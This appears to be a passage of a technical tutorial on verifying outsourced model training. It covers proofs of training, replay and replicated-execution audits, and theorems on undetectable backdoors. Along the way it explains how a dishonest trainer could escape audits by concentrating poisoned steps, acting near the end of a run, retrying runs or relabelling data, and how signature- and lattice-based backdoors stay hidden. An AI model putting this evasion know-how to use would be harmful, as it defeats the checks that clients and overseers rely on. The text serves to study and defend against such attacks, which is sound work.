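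With $s$ cells, the identity tests take on the order of $\sqrt s/\tau^2$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. This saves data only if the algorithm asks about very many combinations of the same cells. For example, twenty unrelated yes-or-no questions can create a million cells, and checking their weights at $\tau = 0.01$ would take about $10^7$ examples, while the client could answer the twenty questions directly with about 33,000 examples.

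The protocol does help, for example, a shop that has room for only 1,000 of 2,000 products and loses a sale whenever a customer asks for one of the others. Each product is a cell, so there are 2,000 cells but more than $10^{600}$ possible selections. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, estimating the loss of every selection needs data from on the order of 100,000 customers, while checking a trainer's sales figures needs data from on the order of 3,000.

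Verification can save much more data when the client has strong prior knowledge. Suppose a million people form half a million couples, and the client can only observe random couples. To learn who is with whom, it would have to see nearly all of them. But if a trainer supplies the full list, the client can check that the list puts everyone in exactly one couple, then observe 29 random couples and look them up in it. If the list omits 10% of the real couples, at least one of the 29 will be missing with 95% probability, regardless of the population size. So few observations are enough only because the client knows that everyone has exactly one partner. If it knows only that nobody has more than a few, it needs on the order of $\sqrt n$ observations for $n$ people.

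### Certificates that anyone can check

Algorithms often choose each question based on earlier answers. Gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, repeatedly finds the direction in which the loss falls fastest and takes a small step that way, so each question depends on the steps already taken. If the same sample is used to answer every question, later questions depend on that sample, which causes the same problem as letting Snoogle see its test score and resubmit. The best known methods need on the order of $\sqrt k/\tau^2$ examples for $k$ such questions, which is close to optimal.

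Ngo and Kim found that checking takes far fewer examples than running the algorithm. Suppose the algorithm uses no random numbers and the trainer publishes the model with all $k$ answers. A client can then rerun the algorithm with these answers to obtain every question before looking at its own data. Because the questions don't depend on the client's sample, one sample can check all the answers. This takes on the order of $\log k/\tau^2$ examples. For a million questions and a tolerance of 0.01, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 87,500 examples for 95% confidence, compared with roughly $10^7$ for running the algorithm, ignoring constants.

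Any number of clients can share the certificate, but each has to rerun the algorithm, so none of them saves computing time. For algorithms that do use random numbers, for example to set starting weights, Ngo and Kim have certificates only when the algorithm draws those numbers in a small, fixed number of rounds. Those certificates are secure only against trainers with limited computing power, and the proof treats a hash function as perfectly random.

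A certificate of this kind shows that the model is a legitimate result of the algorithm on the client's population, but not that it is close to the best in its class. For rich classes, no practical protocol based on such questions can show near-optimality. A client can check $k$ questions with about $\log k/\varepsilon^2$ examples, but verifying near-optimality takes at least about $\sqrt d/\varepsilon^2$, so the number of questions must grow at least exponentially in $\sqrt d$. For $d$ equal to a million, that is about $2^{1000}$ questions, up to a constant factor in the exponent.

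### How far this is from deep networks

No known protocol proves that a large neural network is close to the best of its kind while reducing the amount of data the client needs. The protocol for intervals works because a rule with few endpoints changes its answer in few places, so a coarse description of the population is enough. Mutreja and Shafer suggest that the approach might extend to other classes with this property. But dividing each of 100 input features into ten ranges gives $10^{100}$ cells, and identity testing would take on the order of $10^{50}$ examples.

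The bounds are also a poor guide to real networks because they describe the worst possible population. Image classifiers with tens of millions of weights work well after training on about a million pictures, whereas $d/\varepsilon^2$ would require billions. Since learning needs so much less data than the formula suggests, verification may save no data in practice, even where the bounds predict a saving of $\sqrt d$.

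Certificates for gradient descent are closer to what people do in practice, but a small tolerance on each component can still allow a large error in the whole gradient. Training a network with a million weights for 1,000 steps involves about a billion questions, one per weight at each step. At a tolerance of 0.01, the client needs only about 122,000 examples to check all the answers. But if each of the million components is off by 0.01, the error in the whole gradient has length 10, which may well be longer than the gradient itself. To reduce that length to 0.01, the client would have to make the tolerance 1,000 times smaller and collect a million times as many examples.

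## Checking that the agreed training was carried out

A bank that buys a large neural network from Snoogle can ask for verified execution, meaning evidence that Snoogle ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. This is a fallback, because the bank can't yet get a proof that the network is close to the best of its kind.

In each training step, the program computes the model's answers on a batch of examples (the forward pass), computes the gradient, or how the loss would change with each weight (the backward pass), and adjusts the weights. A run is faithful if every step follows the program and starts from the weights the previous step produced. Snoogle may deviate to save money, by skipping steps or calculating with fewer digits, or to plant a backdoor, by slipping in examples of its own.

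Snoogle can rule this out with a cryptographic proof of training, which shows that it computed every step correctly. A replay audit takes less computation. Snoogle logs the run, and someone reruns a random selection of the steps.

### How a trainer proves a step

Before training starts, Snoogle commits to the data and the starting weights. A commitment is a short fingerprint of a large file. Snoogle can't find a second file with the same fingerprint, but it can later reveal a single entry and prove that the entry belongs to the file. At each step, Snoogle also commits to the new weights and the intermediate results, then proves that all these numbers satisfy the step's equations.

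Most of the computation in a training step is matrix multiplication, and every entry of a matrix product is a long sum. In the refereed protocol of Canetti and colleagues, a second trainer exposes a false sum by pointing to the part that is wrong. The sumcheck protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992, needs only one trainer, because the verifier can detect a false sum by checking polynomials supplied by that trainer at random points.

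Suppose the terms are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and Snoogle claims they add up to 11. The polynomial $f(x,y) = 1 + 2x + y$ takes these four values when $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1.

1. The bank asks for the polynomial $g(x) = f(x,0) + f(x,1)$ and checks that $g(0) + g(1)$ equals the claimed total. The true polynomial is $3 + 4x$, which gives 10, so Snoogle has to send a false one, such as $3 + 5x$.
2. The bank picks a random number, say $x = 7$. Snoogle must now defend the claim that $f(7,0) + f(7,1)$ is 38, although it is really 31. The false polynomial agrees with the true one only at $x = 0$.
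3. The bank asks for $f(7,y)$ as a polynomial in $y$. The true answer, $15 + y$, gives a total of 31, so Snoogle has to lie again, perhaps with $15 + 8y$.
4. The bank picks $y = 4$, where Snoogle's polynomial gives 47. Snoogle's commitment fixes the true value, $f(7,4) = 19$, so the bank rejects.

Snoogle escapes detection only if a random number happens to be a point where a false polynomial agrees with the true one. In practice, all the arithmetic is modulo a prime of about 255 bits, and the polynomials have degree 2, so each false one agrees with the true one at two points at most. A sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds, so the chance of escaping detection is less than 1 in $10^{75}$.

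Some parts of a network, such as exponentials, don't reduce to sums and products. For these, both sides fix a table of correct input–output pairs, and Snoogle proves that every pair it used is in the table. Many of these systems are also zero-knowledge, meaning the bank learns that the step is correct but nothing more about Snoogle's data.

### From logistic regression to language models

The first practical proofs of training covered logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. The proof in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) took close to an hour of preparation for each dataset and up to ten minutes for the rest. *zkDL* (2023) introduced a proof for deep networks, with a special method for the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Kaizen, the system presented in *Zero-Knowledge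 Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image classifier with ten million weights. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 100 days.

Work on language models has focused on fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. A popular form is low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, proved that steps of this method were carried out correctly. Their proof covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the update, for a batch of one example. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also ties the proof to a committed dataset and a declared program. Swapping in a forbidden example, skipping an update or changing a setting makes the proof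 fail.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) reports proofs for models with up to 13 billion weights, but the proofs don't cover any training steps. The trainer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the trainer proves what loss the committed model has on them. The computation needed for the proof therefore doesn't depend on how long the training took.

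| Work | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, about 1,000 weights | The whole training | 10 minutes, plus an hour of preparation |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Image classifier, 10 million weights | One training step | 15 minutes, plus 4 minutes for commitments |
| Liao and colleagues | Language models, 3–13 billion weights | One fine-tuning step on one example | 2–4 minutes, plus 3–9 minutes for commitments |
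| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Language model, size not reported | One fine-tuning step | 17–31 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | Language models, 1.1–1.5 billion weights | Loss of the finished model on 512 tokens | 41–59 seconds, plus 2–3 minutes for commitments |

The proof by Liang and colleagues serves the same purpose as the bank's test on fresh data. A bank that holds the model can run that test itself, so the proof mainly helps clients of a trainer who keeps the weights secret. Liang and colleagues estimated their times by adding up separate measurements of the main operations on synthetic inputs, which gave 131 seconds for 13 billion weights.

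None of these systems proves the training of a whole language model from random starting weights. Liao and colleagues checked proofs in under four seconds, but producing a proof is slow. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), proving a low-rank fine-tuning step takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, the slowest time that Liao and colleagues measured, proving 10,000 steps would take 29 days, not counting the commitments.

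Memory is another limit, because a proof has to account for every intermediate result. When Xia and colleagues proved a step for a 13-billion-weight model on a text of 2,048 tokens, the prover needed 45 gigabytes, which exceeded the memory of one of the two types of graphics processor they used.

### Rounding

All these proofs use exact whole numbers, but graphics processors normally train in floating point, which keeps only a limited number of significant digits. With four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If the two 0.4s are added first, the total is 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001. The result of a long sum therefore depends on the order of the additions, and a graphics processor may change that order from run to run, so Snoogle can honestly repeat a step and get slightly different weights.

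The usual solution is to scale and round the model's numbers to integers before the proof. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang object in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that such a proof covers a different computation from the one the processor performed. If Snoogle trains as usual and separately proves an integer version, the bank gets a proof about a model that differs slightly from the one it receives. The guarantee in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* also holds only within a tolerance for such approximations.

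Das, Gupta and colleagues, in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (November 2026), offer an interactive proof in which both sides may round. Let $C(x)$ be the exact result of a computation and $y$ the result that Snoogle claims. For two thresholds $\Delta_0 < \Delta$, the client

- always accepts an honest trainer if $|y - C(x)| \leq \Delta_0$, and
- rejects with high probability if $|y - C(x)| > \Delta$, whatever the trainer does.

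Between the thresholds, either outcome is possible. When the sumcheck protocol runs on rounded numbers, each check has to allow small errors, and a cheating trainer could use that allowance in every round to shrink a large error until it looked like rounding. To prevent this, Das and colleagues set the allowances in reverse order, starting with the last check, so that an output error above $\Delta$ very probably exceeds the allowance in every round.

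An advantage is that the guarantee covers the exact result, not one particular way of rounding. However, under the proven bound, the number of digits that the two sides need grows roughly in proportion to the depth of the computation, the number of operations that must happen one after another. A thousand training steps in a row are a thousand times as deep as one, while much of today's training uses only 16-bit numbers. The protocol also handles only additions and multiplications, and the work is purely theoretical so far. It looks more promising for single operations than for whole training runs.

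### The odds of catching a false step

In a replay audit, Snoogle first commits to a log of the weights and data at every step. The steps to check are chosen at random only after this commitment. For each chosen step, the auditor loads the logged weights, reruns the step and compares the result with the log.

Suppose the auditor checks each step with probability $p$, independently of the others, and $k$ steps are false. Each false step escapes with probability $1-p$, so the chance of catching at least one is

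$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

| False steps $k$ | Chance of catching one if $p$ = 1% | Share of steps to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.3% |

The length of the run doesn't appear in the formula. Replay is therefore good at catching a trainer who cheats to save money. If Snoogle skipped 1,000 steps of a 100,000-step run to save 1% of the cost, an audit of 1% of the steps would almost certainly catch it.

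Sabotage may require far fewer false steps. If Snoogle spreads 250 poisoned examples over 250 steps, the same audit catches it 92% of the time. If it puts all 250 in one batch, the chance falls to 1%. A single unchecked step can contain any change, even a complete replacement of the weights. Later honest training may weaken a backdoor, so a saboteur would prefer to act near the end. The bank should therefore always check the final steps.

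If the trainer cares only about money, a large enough deposit can deter cheating even when the chance of detection is low. Suppose Snoogle gains $G$ by cheating undetected and loses a deposit $B$ if caught. With a 1% chance of detection, cheating loses money on average only if $B$ is more than $99G$. To deter a fraud worth \$100,000, the bank would have to hold a deposit of more than \$9.9 million.

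### An audit on the trainer's own machine

Liu and Sharma, in *Training Witnesses* (September 2026), built a replay audit for language models. A checking program runs alongside the training on the trainer's hardware:

1. At each step, it records fingerprints of the data, and of the weights and the optimiser's internal state before and after the update.
2. It then computes a random number from these records to decide whether to check the step. Snoogle can't know the answer before the records are final.
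3. If the draw selects the step, the program reruns it and compares the results.
4. It signs each record and links it to the previous one. The bank later checks this chain of records without rerunning anything.

The fingerprint of the weights has to be fast enough to compute at every step. Liu and Sharma multiply the weights by a fixed set of random directions and fingerprint the much smaller result. They prove that any change that leaves this result the same must alter more than a few weights, so spot checks on individual weights are likely to find it. They also searched for harmful changes that the fingerprint would miss on a model with 100 million weights, but it detected every one they tried.

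Tests of the system used models with 100 million to 2 billion weights and checked 1% of the training steps. For the largest model, split across two graphics processors, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Detection rates for added, removed and swapped data closely matched the theory. In the detection tests, the tampering was spread evenly over the run, which makes it easier to catch than a single bad batch.

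The records also include a second kind of fingerprint for short passages of the training data. A client can use these fingerprints to check whether a given text was among those passages, so the bank could confirm that Snoogle did not train on the bank's test applications.

Because the rerun takes place on Snoogle's machine, the bank has to trust the checking program. Liu and Sharma protect the program's core by obfuscating the code, and they assume that the trainer can't forge, extract or modify that core. This is a strong assumption because the trainer owns the machine and can study the program for as long as it likes. A cryptographic proof that the checker ran correctly would make the assumption unnecessary, but Liu and Sharma chose obfuscation for speed.

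They also assume that nobody can break the standard cryptography involved and that each run gets only one attempt. If retries were allowed, a trainer with 300 false steps, who escapes detection 5% of the time, could repeat the run until the false steps went undetected.

### An audit on other machines

An outside auditor doesn't have to trust a program on Snoogle's machine, but the auditor's hardware will round differently. One solution is to force every machine to add numbers in the same order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this increases training time by 1.6–8.2% for a model with 7 billion weights on eight graphics processors. The slowdown is much greater for some ways of splitting a model across processors, because the available settings reduce communication speed by 64–89%.

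Another solution is to tolerate small differences. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, June 2026) first runs the agreed training honestly on different processors and records how much the gradients differ. During the audit, a committee reruns parts of Snoogle's training and rejects Snoogle's run if the committee's gradients differ from Snoogle's by more than this normal range.

Su and colleagues compare gradients because the rule that turns a gradient into an update can hide a deviation. They also compare whole distributions of differences because a single average could hide a large change to a few weights.

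In tests on language, image and image-generation models, the audit detected every case of skipped data, outdated updates, reduced precision and altered data. In other tests, attackers who knew the permitted range tried to steer the model towards chosen wrong answers while staying within that range, but none succeeded. The audit added 14.3% to the computation needed for a run, not counting the initial measurements.

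Honest trainers rarely failed. The false rejection rate stayed below 0.5% when the audit used the same settings as the initial measurements and reached at most 1.1% when the settings differed. But false alarms add up when a trainer must pass every check. If each check had a 0.5% error rate, an honest trainer would fail a 100-check audit 39% of the time.

To save storage, Snoogle keeps a full record only every 2,000 steps, and the committee reruns the whole interval between two records. This changes the odds in the table above. Suppose the committee checks five of the 50 intervals in a run of 100,000 steps. If 2,000 false steps were spread over the run, they would affect nearly every interval, but a trainer who puts them all in one interval escapes detection nine times out of ten.

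Su and colleagues try to detect only deviations that push the gradients outside the permitted range, and they exclude attacks on the optimiser's internal state. They also assume that most of the committee is honest, that somebody measures the normal range honestly, and that trainers respond to financial penalties.

### Proving only a sample

A trainer can also give cryptographic proofs for a random sample of steps. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two earlier systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, that do this. The client does not need to rerun any steps or see the data, but a few false steps are as hard to catch as in a replay audit.

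Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a version for the largest models. The trainer would publish fingerprints of intermediate results during the run, and devices on the network would independently record the traffic between the trainer's machines. An auditor could then demand a proof for any step, and the proof would cover the processor's actual floating-point operations. They estimate that a model with 405 billion weights would cost 2–10% more to train, and that a working prototype would take about three years to build. They list thirteen open problems, and nobody has built the system yet.

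### Hiring several trainers

A bank with no hardware of its own can have cloud companies check each other. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025), one company carries out the whole run in blocks of a few thousand steps. For some blocks, the bank sends the same starting weights, data and instructions to other companies and compares the resulting models.

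Honest companies get slightly different models because of random choices and rounding, but the models should behave similarly. A company that also trains a backdoor into its model should get a noticeably different model. The bank measures the distance between every pair of models and looks for the tightest cluster of distances, which should come from pairs of honest companies. It then uses a statistical test to decide whether the main company's model fits that pattern.

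Distance here means difference in behaviour. To measure it, Jia and colleagues mostly covered parts of each test image and recorded how the model's answers changed. Comparing the weights directly was less safe, because an attacker could train a backdoored model whose weights stayed close to a clean model's.

The main experiment used a small image classifier, eight honest servers and eight malicious ones, each with a different backdoor attack. The method identified 99.6% of the malicious servers. That figure applies to blocks that the bank actually replicates. If $T$ is the length of the run and the bank replicates $m$ blocks of $b$ steps, it covers any given step with probability

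$$\frac{m \cdot b}{T}.$$

Even if the comparison never fails, the chance of catching an attacker who needs only one false step equals the fraction of blocks replicated. With 45 blocks of 2,000 steps, replicating nine gives a 20% chance. If two extra companies each repeat those nine blocks, they perform 36,000 additional steps, or 40% of the original run. Having both companies replicate every block would triple the total computation.

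The method depends on enough companies being honest and not colluding. If most of them planted the same backdoor, their models would form the tightest cluster and an honest company would appear to be cheating. A compromised training library that all of them used could have the same effect without collusion. Jia and colleagues exclude such attacks on the underlying software.

Evidence also conflicts on whether the method withstands attackers who know how it works. Jia and colleagues found that it withstood several attempts to imitate a clean model. Su and colleagues later reported that their attack got past it in at least one setting. They were promoting a rival method, but one successful attack is enough to show that a defence can fail.

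### What a perfect proof of training leaves open

Even a proof of every training step, with no approximation, doesn't show that the committed data are correct. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) distinguish computational integrity, which such a proof provides, from data integrity. They point out that proving where data came from doesn't show that the source was correct.

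If Snoogle collected the loan records, it could relabel a few hundred of them before committing to them, so that defaulters whose requested amount ends in 77 appear to have repaid. The agreed program would then teach the model to approve such applications, and every step would pass the check. Jia and colleagues note that an attacker can create a backdoor even with clean data, merely by rearranging the examples. The agreement therefore has to fix the order too, and it also matters who chooses the random numbers.

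The agreed program may also be poorly designed. For example, it may train for too few steps, change the weights too much at each step or use a network that is too small. If the bank wrote the program, the model can have a valid proof of training and still suffer from the bank's own mistakes. If Snoogle wrote it, the proof doesn't show that Snoogle is good at designing training programs.

A sensible program can still give a bad result, because different random starting weights lead to different models. Snoogle could run the program honestly twenty times, with new random numbers each time, and deliver the worst model with a valid proof. A test on fresh data would at least reveal the model's loss.

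*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) bases its proof on how close the model is to the optimum instead of on the training steps. For some simple models, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, the function that training minimises is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. If its curvature is at least $\mu$ in every direction and the gradient at the delivered weights has length $g$, those weights are at most $g/\mu$ from the best ones for the training data. For example, if the gradient has length 0.001 and $\mu$ is 0.1, the weights are within 0.01 of the best ones. For a deep network, a small gradient proves much less, because the gradient is also zero at a poor local minimum.

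## Why inspecting the model cannot rule out a backdoor

Once the bank has Snoogle's finished classifier, it can test it on fresh examples and on applications it invents, read every weight and run any detection software it likes. For years, researchers published detectors, and others published backdoors that got past them. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient, reliable detector exists for some kinds of model, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

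### What counts as a backdoor

Their definition starts from an honest training algorithm, the one the client expects the trainer to run. A backdoor for it consists of two other efficient algorithms. One takes the training data and returns a classifier $\tilde h$ together with a secret key. The other takes the key and an input $x$, and returns an altered input $x'$ that is close to $x$ but gets the opposite label:

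$$\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x),$$

where +1 stands for "approve" and −1 for "refuse". "Close" means within a fixed distance, which might be the number of entries that change. With the key, Snoogle can turn a refused application into an approved one by editing a few digits.

The definition has to include the honest algorithm because judging whether a model is suspicious requires some idea of what an honestly trained one looks like. If a bank ordered a single income threshold and received a network with a million weights, it would know something was wrong, but the same network would look normal to a bank that had ordered one.

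The backdoor is undetectable if, for every data distribution, $\tilde h$ is computationally indistinguishable from a classifier $h$ that the honest algorithm produces. An efficient detector that flags 3% of honest models then also flags 3% of backdoored ones, up to a negligible difference. If the bank estimated a 10% chance of a backdoor before the scan, it should keep that estimate afterwards, whatever the result.

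An undetectable backdoor can't noticeably harm accuracy. Counting mistakes on fresh examples is an efficient test, so if backdoored models had a clearly higher loss, the bank could use this test to distinguish them from honestly trained ones. The same reasoning applies to anything else the bank can measure efficiently, such as the approval rate in each region.

### What the client can look at

Goldwasser and colleagues define three versions of undetectability, which differ in the client's access to the model. With statistical access, the client learns only averages over the data distribution, such as the loss. With black-box access, it can choose inputs and see the model's answers. With white-box access, it has the full description, including every weight. A backdoor that is white-box undetectable is also black-box undetectable, because anyone with the weights can run the model on any input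 they choose.

Suppose the bank catches some of Snoogle's customers and obtains hundreds of applications in both their original and altered forms. If the backdoor has a separate property called non-replicability, these examples don't help anybody produce a new triggered application.

The formal definition compares two attackers who both try to produce a pair of nearby inputs that get different labels. One has only the model, while the other can also submit inputs and get back their triggered versions. For every efficient attacker with this extra access, there must be one without it who succeeds almost as often. The attacker with extra access can't reuse a triggered input it received, because copying one wouldn't show that it can produce its own.

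The definition has to be comparative because ordinary classifiers already have adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that they mislabel even though nobody planted a trigger. Most models could not satisfy a definition that required these examples to be impossible to find.

Non-replicability protects the bank from copycats, but it also keeps the bank from generating further triggered applications to study.

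### Any model, if the client can only query it

The broadest of the 2022 theorems is that every training algorithm has a backdoor that is both black-box undetectable and non-replicable, assuming only that one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can reverse them except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example, since recovering the primes from the product seems to be hard for ordinary computers.

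The proof relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model and the original give different answers only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Finding such an input without the key would mean forging a signature, which the bank cannot do in reasonable time if the signature scheme is secure. Cryptographers had shown by 1990 that one-way functions are enough to build secure signature schemes.

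Suppose each guess succeeds with probability $2^{-128}$, a common target in cryptography. If the bank sent a billion queries a second for a hundred years, its chance of finding a triggered input would be about 1 in $10^{20}$.

The theorem covers even training algorithms that nobody has invented yet, but it doesn't guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from a client who reads the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that such a client may be able to see that the network contains a backdoor. Even then, the client can't find an input that triggers it. The bank could therefore know that Snoogle had cheated without having an example of a wrongly approved application.

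The inputs must also be long enough to hold a signature, which typically takes a few hundred bits. An image has plenty of room, but a loan form with five short fields may not.

### Networks whose weights look innocent

The 2022 paper has white-box results for two kinds of network with one hidden layer. Both use random features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The hidden layer computes many random combinations of the input numbers and applies a simple function to each, which is a cosine in one kind of network and ReLU in the other. Training never changes this layer and only adjusts how much weight each result gets in the final answer.

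Random features make a proof possible because an honest trainer draws the hidden layer's weights independently from a known normal distribution. According to the theorems, a trainer can replace these draws with others that look just as random and come with a key, then follow the rest of the algorithm honestly.

The guarantees for the two kinds of network differ:

- In the cosine network, the key flips the label of any input whose score isn't extremely close to the boundary between the two labels. This works with any method of training the final layer, including methods designed to resist adversarial examples.
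- In the ReLU network, the key works in one direction only, for instance from "refuse" to "approve". That is the only direction Snoogle's customers would pay for. Goldwasser and colleagues give only a sketch of this proof.

Both backdoors are replicable. In the cosine network, an observer who sees one application before and after the change can make the same change to any other application. The 2022 paper leaves open whether a natural training algorithm can have a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

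The cosine result assumes that lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in a grid of points, are hard. In two dimensions it is easy to find the grid point closest to the origin (other than the origin itself), but in hundreds of dimensions nobody knows a fast way to find it, or even a point that is roughly the closest. The theorem assumes that at least one of two such problems is hard for quantum computers in the worst case, meaning that no fast quantum algorithm solves it for every lattice.

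The ReLU result relies on the planted clique problem. Suppose that in a population of a million people, each pair are friends independently with probability one half. The largest group of mutual friends will very probably have fewer than 40 members. Now suppose someone picks 200 people at random and makes them all friends with each other. An inspector with unlimited time would notice such a large group. But when the planted group is much smaller than the square root of the population, which is 1,000 here, no known polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell whether anyone planted one.

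### Why a good detector would solve a hard problem

Suppose a company sells software that detects backdoors in cosine networks. A mathematician has a table of numbers and wants to know whether they are pure noise or noise with a faint hidden pattern. She uses the table as the hidden layer of a cosine network, trains the final layer honestly, and runs the detector on the network.

If the table is pure noise, she has built exactly the network that honest training produces, and if it contains the pattern, exactly the network that a dishonest trainer would deliver. She can therefore use the detector's output on the network to tell whether the table contains the pattern, without needing the key.

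Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang proved in 2021 that telling such tables apart is at least as hard as the worst-case lattice problems. A working detector would therefore lead to a fast quantum algorithm for problems that cryptographers have tried to solve for decades. Even a detector that flagged 51% of backdoored networks and 50% of honest ones, however large the networks were, would refute the assumption.

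The argument doesn't depend on how the detector works, so it applies equally to statistical tests, human experts with computers and neural networks trained to spot backdoors. Spectral methods, a popular family of detectors, look for unusual directions in which a model's internal values vary. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that these methods can't find the backdoor in the cosine network unless they also solve lattice problems.

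Some evidence that the pattern is hard to find doesn't depend on lattices. For closely related pattern-finding problems, researchers have proved that any method relying only on estimated averages needs more than polynomial effort. The bank's obstacle is computing time, since the weights contain enough information for an inspector with unlimited time to find the pattern.

All these proofs describe what happens as networks grow, and none gives the size at which a dishonest trainer could safely hide a backdoor in a particular network. Lattice-based encryption standards use hundreds of dimensions, so a loan application with thirty numbers is probably too small to contain a lattice problem that a determined bank couldn't solve. A medical scan with a million pixels is easily large enough.

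### Certificates of robustness

A bank that can't detect backdoors might hope to prove instead that no small change to an application alters the classifier's decision. A classifier with this property is called robust, and it has no backdoor that works through small changes.

Goldwasser and colleagues explain why undetectable backdoors prevent a certifier from establishing that a classifier is robust. If an ideal training algorithm, one whose classifiers are always robust, has an undetectable backdoor, a dishonest trainer can deliver a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test can tell it from a robust one. An efficient certifier that approves 99% of the honest classifiers would also approve about 99% of the backdoored ones, so its approval would not be evidence of robustness.

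The same argument also helps the bank. Suppose a certifier reads the weights and never approves a classifier that a small change to the input can fool. It then rejects every model with a backdoor triggered by changes that small. If it often approves models from some training algorithm, it distinguishes them from backdoored ones, so that algorithm can't have a white-box undetectable backdoor with changes of that size.

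A linear classifier, for example, adds up weighted fields and approves when the total reaches a threshold. A bank that reads the rule can compute exactly how much each field would have to change to reverse a decision, so the trainer cannot hide a trigger that works with smaller changes.

The signature-based theorem shows that a certifier that can only query the model cannot produce useful robustness certificates for any training algorithm, provided the inputs are long enough. If the certifier can read the weights, the obstacle depends on the training algorithm. A client who wants certified robustness therefore has a reason to choose the type of model before hiring the trainer, and may have to accept a simpler, less accurate one.

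### Inspectors with unlimited computing power

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues removed the limit on the inspector's computing power for a class of networks with many layers. With their kind of backdoor, a large change to the input causes almost no change in the output, whereas in the 2022 results a small change to the input causes a large one.

A security system can recognize faces with a network that turns each photograph into a list of numbers, treating two photographs with nearly equal lists as the same person. Someone with a backdoor key for such a network could take any photograph and produce a clearly different image with an almost identical list. Bogdanov and colleagues call such a pair a colliding example and warn that people could use collisions to cause false or missed matches in sensitive systems.

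Their theorem applies to networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a fixed matrix of independent normal random numbers, which reduces $n$ input numbers to a much smaller number $m$. Training never changes this matrix.
- The remaining layers, taken together, roughly preserve distances. Points that are far apart must not end up very close together, or the other way round.
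- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The condition on distances excludes most ordinary classifiers, because their later layers compress the data to a few scores. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore tested their method on a network that outputs lists of numbers for other models to use. They trained it on 60,000 small pictures of clothing and tested on another 10,000. A simple classifier that used the network's output reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. So a network can meet the conditions and still learn something useful, at least on an easy task.

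### A small difference that remains

The guarantee in this theorem is statistical. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks is at most about

$$\sqrt{m/n},$$

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For $n$ = 10,000 and $m$ = 100, this is 0.1. No detector can do better than the true distance, even with unlimited time.

But this distance shrinks too slowly as the network grows to count as negligible in the cryptographic sense. The bound is also nearly tight, because Bogdanov and colleagues describe a fast test that comes close to it. The test adds up the squares of all the numbers in the first layer. With $n$ = 10,000 and $m$ = 100, the total is about 1,000,000 for an honest network and about 999,900 for a backdoored one, but chance typically moves it by about 1,400. If the bank flags every network whose total is below the midpoint, it flags about 51.4% of backdoored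 networks and 48.6% of honest ones.

That is almost useless for judging one network, but it would help a regulator who has many networks from the same trainer, because small differences add up. If every network had its own independent backdoor, about 2,200 networks would be enough to detect with 95% confidence that the trainer was planting them.

Because this test is efficient, the backdoor doesn't meet the 2022 definition of white-box undetectability, which requires a negligible difference for every efficient detector. But an inspector with unlimited time can detect the 2022 backdoors, so neither guarantee implies the other.

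The theorem gives only a weak guarantee for the demonstration on pictures of clothing. The network's first layer reduces 784 numbers to 256, so $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.57, and a bound that large does not rule out an effective detector. Bogdanov and colleagues leave precise estimates for particular network sizes to future work.

### How much the key is worth

A backdoor only matters if the key lets its holder do something that others can't. To measure this, Bogdanov and colleagues define backdoor strength. Let $\delta_0$ be the largest distance between the two outputs in any collision that the key produces. Let $\delta_1$ be a distance such that no efficient algorithm without the key can find a collision that close, except with negligible probability. The strength is

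$$\frac{\delta_1}{\delta_0},$$

and the key gives an advantage if this ratio is greater than 1.

For their networks, the proven strength is at least about

$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\xi\sqrt{nm}},$$

where $\xi$ measures how much the later layers distort distances. This relies on the hardness of lattice problems and again ignores smaller factors. With $n$ = 10,000 and $m$ = 100, the numerator is about $10^{30}$ and $\sqrt{nm}$ is 1,000, so the strength is about $10^{27}/\xi$.

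Adding layers can eliminate this guaranteed advantage. With a common default setting, each layer's activation function can multiply the distortion by up to 100. Even if the layers add no other distortion, the formula gives a strength of about $10^7$ for ten layers but less than 1 for fourteen. The key might still be valuable in the fourteen-layer network, but the theorem no longer proves it.

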